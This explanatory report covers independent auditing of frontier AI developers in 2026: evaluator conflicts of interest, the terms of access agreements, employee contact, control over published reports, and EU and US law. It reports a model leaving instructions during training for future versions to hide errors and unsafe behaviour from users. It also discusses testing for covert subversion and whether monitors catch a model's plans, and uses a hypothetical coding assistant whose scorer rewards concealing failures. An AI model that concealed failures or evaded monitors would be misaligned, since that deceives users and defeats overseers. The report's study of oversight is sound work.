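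Evaluators who depend on a company for access may agree to too little testing time because the company could refuse them access if they insisted on more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days. It reduced the scope of its work and then got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators use says that 20 are often necessary.

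### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an auditor that works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly.

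Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group the previous December, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. The group helps businesses adopt Anthropic's products, so a damaging report from Faculty could reduce sales in another part of Accenture. This resembles Andersen's position at Enron, although the auditor here has a stake in selling the client's product as well as in keeping the client.

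On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions for evaluation organisations:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them.
- They should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- They should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.

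Accenture appears to fail the second condition, unless a business group with 30,000 trained staff does not count as significant. The third condition permits a fixed fee from the developer, so Anthropic's direct funding does not necessarily violate it. All three conditions let the developer choose the evaluator, so an organisation could meet them all and still worry about whether it will be invited back.

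Anthropic did not answer NPR's questions about the conflict. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which do not mention the conflict. Anthropic has defended other parts of the arrangement, saying that it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Anthropic expects to use several evaluators at once and believes Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. A second evaluator without the commercial tie would be a real improvement if it examined some of the same claims and could report any disagreement.

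### Goodfire as supplier and assessor

OpenAI also faced questions in November, when it announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Goodfire is a startup that sells interpretability tools. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand the security breaches the company's AI had caused.

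ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, relayed more details from that report. A senior OpenAI manager had suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other business deal with it. The suggested price was over four times the startup's February valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's managers decided that the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

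Anthropic's stake is small relative to Goodfire's value, and it could bias Goodfire against OpenAI as easily as in favour of Anthropic. The open letter's condition about ownership sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether a minority stake violates it. The abandoned purchase is a more serious concern because, if Goodfire's owners still hope for an offer, they have a reason to please the possible buyer, even if nobody mentions a price again. None of the letter's three conditions clearly covers this incentive.

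Goodfire is acting as a supplier to OpenAI. Its researchers will monitor OpenAI's training runs, help to correct unwanted behaviour and publish some of what they learn, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but if Goodfire later assessed a model it had helped to correct, it would be judging its own work. OpenAI could avoid this problem by treating Goodfire as a contractor and having others assess the models.

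OpenAI has responded to concerns about conflicts of interest mostly with procedures. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cool-off periods. OpenAI also reviews and approves the individual Transluce staff who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats this approval as a reason to doubt the assessors' independence. A company has to be able to turn away people who might steal from it, but it could use the same power to exclude a sharp critic. Misuse would be easier to spot if the company gave written reasons for each refusal to someone outside it.

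Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called all four organisations good picks and credible partners, but criticised the access they would get. Even when a developer chooses well, the public has no protection if its next choice is worse.

### Too few auditors

A developer that wanted a perfectly independent auditor might not find one. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Only some of them study the inside of models. The developers' own staff have much of the experience, because until recently few other people could study the largest closed models.

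The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how having too few people can weaken an audit. The three researchers had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI tools can help auditors search, but someone still has to check the results.

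Security terms could make the shortage worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that developers and evaluators had discussed preventing people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If only 12 specialists could do a certain kind of examination, and each team needed four, examinations at three developers would occupy all of them. The rule would protect trade secrets but also stop auditors from comparing one developer's practices with another's.

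### People who move between auditors and developers

With so few specialists, many auditors will have worked for a developer or will want to. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Reformers have ties to developers too. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, comes from a group led by AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief (Fortune, 2026).

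Koivula and Tlaie single out shares as a problem because people who leave AI companies often cannot sell theirs for some time. An auditor with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report cut their value by 5%. The value of a job offer is harder to calculate, and an auditor who hopes to join the developer next year may write a gentler report without discussing it with anyone.

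*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A long ban on auditing by any former developer employee would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. A narrower rule would exclude fewer of them by letting someone who left OpenAI last spring audit Google but not OpenAI, and barring anyone from auditing a company whose shares they own. There should also be a rule for auditors who go to work for a developer they audited, because they would bring knowledge of the secret tests.

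### Pooled funding

To separate payment from selection, Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to

0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million and 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

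A moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so even the smaller contribution could pay for several. Finding enough auditors would then be a bigger obstacle than money, although a dependable income would let evaluators train more of them. Most evaluators are currently non-profits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

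A fund would be closer to the Gujarat system than anything developers have agreed to so far, but not the same. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the pool themselves, and the regulator's authority backed the assignments. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the AI fund and an independent non-profit to run it. If contributions stay voluntary, companies that dislike a report can stop paying. Fixed multi-year contributions would help prevent that. A developer can also refuse the auditor the fund picks, unless a contract or a law obliges it to admit that auditor.

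Koivula and Tlaie would also require assessors to change companies after a set period, as UK-listed companies must change auditors. Gujarat's old system had a similar limit, but its auditors still filed false reports. Rotation can keep auditors from getting too close to a client, but it does little if the next client also chooses its auditor.

### Accreditation and auditing the auditors

Accreditation would let buyers and regulators see who is qualified. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Under such a programme, a certificate in reviewing company policies would not qualify its holder to sign off on an examination of a model's activations.

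An exam for that work could ask candidates to sort normal models from models with planted faults. If candidates had to classify at least eight out of ten models correctly, someone who guessed would have a 5.5% chance of passing, which is tolerable, but a good auditor who is right 80% of the time would have only a 68% chance. The exam would need more models to separate the two better, which would raise its cost. The examiners would also have to keep making new models, because candidates would tell others about the ones they had seen.

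A certificate shows that auditors are competent, but someone still has to check their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US accounting oversight board. This body would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also includes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. Protecting careless auditors too would remove one of the few reasons for them to be careful.

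The new body would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists and would need its own rules on conflicts of interest. It could start with checks that require more common skills. Its staff could draw a random sample of results from each audit's logs, recompute them, and check whether the auditor had opened the records the report relies on.

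## Agreeing what auditors may see and publish

Even a skilled and independent auditor can write a misleading report if the developer chose which models and records to show. The two sides therefore sign an access agreement before work starts, which sets out what the auditor may examine and publish. For the coding assistant, if the agreement left out even one item, such as the scoring code, the auditor could not test the claim about what training rewarded.

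Auditors and developers have no standard agreement to start from. OpenAI told NPR in November 2026 that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### How the terms changed during 2026

METR used a questionnaire for its pilot Frontier Risk Report on four AI companies, published in May 2026. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied updated answers on the questionnaire's key claims and let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version through an API. METR could also read the raw chain of thought.

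From 21 July to 11 August that year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI and test how it monitors its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that stayed on the premises.

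METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported on it in August. Their three researchers had agreed on seven questions in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI originally planned for two days on site. Reuters reports that the work grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

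In September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, calling it "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published.

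OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September and said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

### The four agreements of 16 November

The table combines the announcements by Transluce and Apollo Research with OpenAI's summaries, which Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes at length. Some details of Apollo Research's access come from TechCrunch, as cited in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash means OpenAI's summary of the agreement gives no detail.

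| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures OpenAI missed | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs, improve alignment |
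| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, rewards, reasoning traces, monitoring records | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and test runs, monitoring records, all from the one run | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Models and systems, through Goodfire's interpretability platform |
| Internals | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
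| Duration | Four months, six people | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI has approved | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Audience | Public | Public, under OpenAI's general plan | Public, with the full version for a board committee | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | Two reports, after redaction | – | One report, after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models | Some findings as the work proceeds |

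Only Goodfire's agreement clearly includes access to the models' internals, and it is also the one written mainly for OpenAI's benefit. The public may therefore learn least from the team that examines the models most closely.

The other three agreements mention checkpoints or unreleased models, but this does not necessarily mean access to weights. The published terms let Apollo Research query checkpoints and METR sample from them, and neither requires access to activations. OpenAI has also promised Apollo Research and Transluce the tools and computing power for independent testing, so they may receive more than the summaries list, and readers will have to check the final reports to find out.

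The omission matters most for Apollo Research, which had argued earlier in the year that evaluators need white-box access. Its pilot will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its own or a successor's alignment or controls. Apollo Research can use reasoning traces to test whether OpenAI's monitors catch plans that a model writes down, but it would need activations to look for unwritten plans.

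### Employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. An employee can follow up a rumour by asking a colleague or searching old messages, but the assessors can do little of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", OpenAI's messaging system, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees.

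Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, responded to such criticism by saying that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims. OpenAI also expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points are reasonable, but neither matches what Altman promised in September. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn see the November terms as a retreat from his pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already committed publicly.

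### What the audit is about

The agreement has to say which claims the auditor will test. Apollo Research's pilot has four, in two stages:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Someone could prove each of these wrong, and together they cover most of a model's life inside the company. The first also relates to a recent incident. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A team with training records could find out whether the rewards encouraged this.

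The terms limit Apollo Research to the agreed claims, named models and set periods. These limits help a team finish, but the agreement should also cover discoveries outside them. If Apollo Research noticed customers' passwords in the training data, for example, it would need to know whom it could tell.

A developer that defines an audit's scope tends to start from its own claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about safety or provide more evidence on them. METR's proposal for alignment assessments, published in October 2026, starts instead from the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment, including analysis of incidents inside the company, with Hugging Face as its example. According to Mother Jones, METR thought independent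 experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the company's training code and simulation tools.

METR's agreement covers much less than the proposal, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its scope is "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more, but only within one reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

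| | METR's October proposal | First phase of the November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The worst plausible outcomes from a developer's agents | Misaligned behaviour in one run |
| Incidents | Analysis of incidents inside the company | Monitoring records from that run |
| Tools | Training code and simulation tools, much as an employee would have | Samples from checkpoints and records of training and test runs |
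| Choice of experiments | Independent | Independent, within the agreed run, access and resources |

The narrower agreement protects METR by requiring that the run be OpenAI's largest, so the company cannot offer one it already knows to be free of problems. METR could also examine a single run more thoroughly than a whole company. But a good result would not show how agents from other runs behave when OpenAI's staff use them every day, which is the kind of question the proposal was meant to answer.

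Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called METR's terms extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step. Mowshowitz makes the more serious objection that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo Research may come across evidence of this when it reads monitoring records, although its claims are about what the models do. Transluce could come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks. The assessment would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

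### Models, records, time and computing power

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Suppose the same rule applied to the coding assistant, and the auditor found that the public version hid failures in 0.1% of tasks and the internal version in 2%. The public would see only the first figure. In Transluce's case, the full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the research teams would see both. Transluce announced the restriction beforehand, so outside readers know that results about internal models are left out, but they cannot tell whether those results are good or bad.

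An agreement to provide "the transcripts" is too vague. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers got a more complete set only after noticing that some were missing, and by then they were on their last visit. A better clause would specify the period, the systems and the expected number of records, and require delivery before the on-site work begins. For an agreement like METR's, which provides samples, the clause should also require the auditor to draw the samples.

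The working time available to evaluators has varied enormously. Three researchers on site for six days could put in at most

3 × 6 = 18 person-days

on the Hugging Face investigation. The monitoring pilot ran over 16 weekdays, which gave its two researchers at most 32. If all six of Apollo Research's people work full time for four months, or about 17 weeks, they will have

6 × 17 × 5 = 510 person-days.

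That is a substantial improvement, but the number of days doesn't indicate how long the team will wait for approvals. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so they include the end-of-year holidays.

Parts of the system may also change while the auditors study it. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the summer pilot, so METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An agreement can reserve a few days for a return visit, which would add little to the original work.

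Computing power limits what an auditor can conclude from finding no misconduct. Supporting a claim that misconduct occurs in fewer than one task in 10,000, for example, takes about 30,000 runs without a single case, so a budget for 3,000 runs is not enough. OpenAI will pay for the computing in Transluce's pilot. A promise to provide the computing power an assessment "needs" does not settle who decides how much that is, so the parties should calculate how many runs the intended claim requires and write down the number.

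### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an auditor which records exist and which are misleading. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots."

In Apollo Research's pilot, OpenAI selects the employees whom the team may speak to. Apollo Research can suggest candidates, and OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. A company has a fair reason to want some control, since an engineer might disclose plans unrelated to the audit. But this rule means that an employee cannot warn the auditors without the company knowing. The agreement could provide another route, such as an outside lawyer who takes confidential reports and passes on the substance without naming the employee.

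Apollo Research may publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning it confirms the information on the record, or if Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells the auditor of the coding assistant that the team replaced the scorer halfway through training because the old one rewarded hidden failures. The auditor first checks the change history. If it shows the replacement and the old scorer still runs, the auditor can test that scorer and publish the result without mentioning the engineer. If the history is missing, the auditor asks the company to attest to the engineer's account. If the company declines, readers learn only that the auditor asked for confirmation and did not get it.

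This rule is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do real damage. It also encourages auditors to look for records instead of relying on what they hear. But after a refusal, auditors can't tell whether the engineer was wrong or the company doesn't want to admit that the engineer was right. The request can also expose the source. If only five approved employees worked on the scorer, the company will have a good idea who talked.

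### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Employees had reason to think about that risk in autumn 2026. In the week before 8 October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. The three then published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee. They urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to outside evaluators and said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

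Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

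OpenAI gave a different account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports its statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a further company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

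Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to work less with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, though on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an approved employee may now hesitate before answering an auditor's question. A written rule would help both sides. It could list the subjects approved employees may discuss and the material they may show, and bar the company from punishing anyone for staying within the list. If the company later alleged a breach, it would have to name the item the employee had disclosed.

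### Who controls the published text

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. They said the companies feared that reports could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources.

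Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides established a working relationship. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty would need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

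The published terms are better evidence than the anonymous sources, who were describing private talks that were still changing. The terms show that OpenAI's evaluators gained more freedom during the year.

| Work at OpenAI | OpenAI's control over the text | What the evaluator could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approval of the whole post | That OpenAI had required approval |
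| Monitoring pilot, July to August | Redaction, and publication of only a broad summary of a 61-page report | Could not independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redaction of non-public information, comments on the draft | How the comments and redactions had affected the report |
| Apollo Research and Transluce, November | Redaction of confidential information | How redactions affect the conclusions |

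Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from the team for that reason.

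These promises are hard to enforce, because information about a model's risks is often commercially sensitive too. The coding assistant's scoring rules, for example, are both a trade secret and the evidence for the claim about training. A company that disliked the finding could have genuine grounds to object to publishing the rules. The auditor could still report that one rule gave higher scores to replies that concealed a failure, and how often this happened, without revealing the rule itself. The full version could go to someone with a duty to read it.

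The definition of confidential information deserves as much attention as the clause on redaction. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If such a contract defined everything the evaluator learns on site as confidential, the developer could block almost any sentence in the report without claiming an editorial veto. A narrower definition would list categories, such as model architecture and customers' names, and state that the existence and severity of a fault are never confidential.

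Even a complete list of redactions would not show all of a company's influence on a report. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, stood by their findings, and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their drafting, editing and redacting. It is to their credit that they disclosed this, because readers cannot tell when an evaluator has softened a sentence for that reason without saying so.

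Delay can also weaken a report. OpenAI's principles ask for time to fix problems before publication, which makes sense for a fault that attackers could use. Publishing a finding about how the company trains its models carries no such danger, and after a long delay, customers could already have moved on to the next model. The agreement should set separate deadlines for the two kinds of finding.

### When the two sides disagree

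Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest published procedure. Transluce first raises disputes about access, redactions or other conditions with a contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to the company's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. Transluce may ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

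Everyone with authority in this procedure belongs to OpenAI's governance, so Transluce's leverage is what it can tell the public. That may be enough for a minor dispute. But if OpenAI withheld the one record that could refute a safety claim, Transluce could explain the problem publicly but could not obtain the record. A later agreement could name an outside arbitrator with the necessary security clearance, who would read the disputed passage and the company's reason for removing it, and decide within ten working days. Developers may not accept a binding decision about their secrets, but even an advisory opinion that the auditor could publish would help readers more than two conflicting statements.

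The first public test of these terms may concern access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which could leave the team unable to reach a definitive finding. The article may only restate the limits that Apollo Research published in November, so it needs confirmation from Apollo Research before anyone relies on it. If OpenAI did cut back access after work began, Apollo Research's right to explain the limits on its work would matter more than any other term it negotiated.

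### Clauses that let a reader judge the limits

Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. An agreement can require this kind of disclosure from the start. The draft clauses below build on 2026 arrangements, and the deadline in the sixth clause is only a suggestion.

| Draft clause | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|
| The report names every model version the auditor examined, and every version it requested but did not receive. | Whether the findings cover the model in use |
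| The report lists each request for access, with its date and the developer's answer. | Whether relevant evidence was out of reach |
| The report marks each redaction where it occurs and gives the type of information removed. | Which conclusions have lost part of their support |
| The auditor may explain how any redaction, refusal or missing attestation weakens a conclusion. | How much confidence remains |
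| The auditor lists changes of substance or emphasis that it made after the developer's comments. | Whether the developer softened the report |
| The developer has 20 working days to request redactions, after which the auditor may publish. | How old the findings are, and who caused any delay |
| The report says who chose the employees interviewed, and how many the developer refused. | Whether the auditor heard from only one side |
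| The report gives the date on which access ended and says whether the auditor retested any fixes. | Whether a repair is the developer's claim or the auditor's finding |

If a developer considers the name of an unreleased model confidential, the auditor can list it as "one internal model". Readers will still know that the model exists and that the findings do not cover it.

Suppose the auditor reports no sign that the coding assistant knowingly misreports tests. The auditor also states that the company provided activations from the public version but refused them for the internal one, removed the number of the layer that the probe reads, and declined to confirm why engineers had changed the scorer in March. The missing layer number makes the work harder to repeat but hardly affects the finding. Because the change to the scorer is unexplained, the auditor should leave the separate claim about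 training undecided. A customer of the public version could give the finding some weight, but anyone worried about the internal version, which can edit the company's training code, would have to ask for another audit.

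## Making access a legal condition of deployment

An access agreement binds only the company that signs it, and that company can offer narrower terms next time. A law could make auditor access a condition of release, but none of the laws described below does so for frontier models in general. The EU can demand a frontier model's weights, but it does not have to approve the model before release. Illinois will require a yearly audit, but companies can release models without waiting for it. The EU does require some high-risk systems to have a certificate before they are sold.

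### What the law required in autumn 2026

The first table lists the rules that require companies to give outsiders access to their AI systems, along with the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Most of the rules come from the EU's AI Act, which treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. A notified body is an organisation that governments authorise to check certain products before sale.

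| Rule | Who must let whom in | To what | When | Penalty for refusal | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Providers of general-purpose models must admit the Commission | Documents and information, not weights or activations | On request, by a set date | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The same providers must admit the Commission or its experts | The model, including weights and activations if the request covers them | On request, by a set date | Same as Article 91 | Yes, through a separate decision |
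| EU Code of Practice | Signatories promise to admit outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access, which the Code doesn't define | During evaluations of the most advanced models | No separate fine | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | Providers of high-risk systems must admit national authorities | Documents and datasets, source code as a last resort, no mention of weights or activations | When an authority needs it | Set by each member state | Not by itself |
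| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Providers of some high-risk systems must admit a notified body | Datasets, and as a last resort the trained model and its parameters | Before sale | No certificate | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must admit an auditor they hire | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, no mention of weights or activations | Yearly from 2028 | Set in a separate part of the Act | Not through the audit |

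In the version of the AI Act on the European Commission's website, Article 91 lets the Commission ask a company for documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials are investigating an EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 sets the fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to get information as the foundation of the others, since officials cannot judge compliance without it.

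Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, gives the details. An evaluation can go through these steps:

1. The AI Office consults a board of member states' representatives. It may also discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with the company.
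2. The Commission issues a decision that states the purpose, the kind of access, the deadline and the fines for refusal. The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity.
3. The Commission may appoint independent experts, after looking for shared ownership and for contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert if it gives reasons.
4. The company provides access without technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can make it switch off logging, so that the company does not learn the tests.
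5. If the Commission is considering a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

The access can include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the company's employees can use. The regulation also allows officials to "inspect and modify the system state" while they interact with the model, which would cover activations, though it does not use that word. The Commission does not have to ask for all of this, and it must choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation.

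The Commission can also keep a model off the market as an interim measure, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. A refusal to give access could count as a breach, but it would not prove that the risk is urgent.

For high-risk systems, authorities and notified bodies get access to the model's parts only as a last resort. Under *Article 74*, an authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. *Annex VII* sets a similar test before a notified body can examine the trained model, from which it could compute activations itself. These rules matter less for now because the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

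#### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally Senate Bill 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act, including whether it follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. Suppose the company promises in its framework to run a hacking test before every release. The auditor would check that it ran the tests and acted on the results, but might never need access to the model's weights. A company could get a good report by following a weak framework.

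The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The state will therefore know that an audit took place but may not be able to check the evidence.

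From January 2027, Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers details such as the company's identity, addresses and owners. A legislature could make deployment conditional on auditor access in the same way.

#### Other measures in the United States

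| Measure | What it does about outside examination | Status | Reaches weights or activations? | Can an audit under it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Requires safety disclosures and incident reports, but no independent audit | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires no independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No |
| California SB 813 | Creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations | Takes effect in January 2027 | Only if the developer agrees | No |
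| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for them | Signed in September 2026 | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposes federal rules | A bill, not law | No duty at present | No effect at present |
| White House Accord | Records promises on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026 | Only if the company agrees | No |

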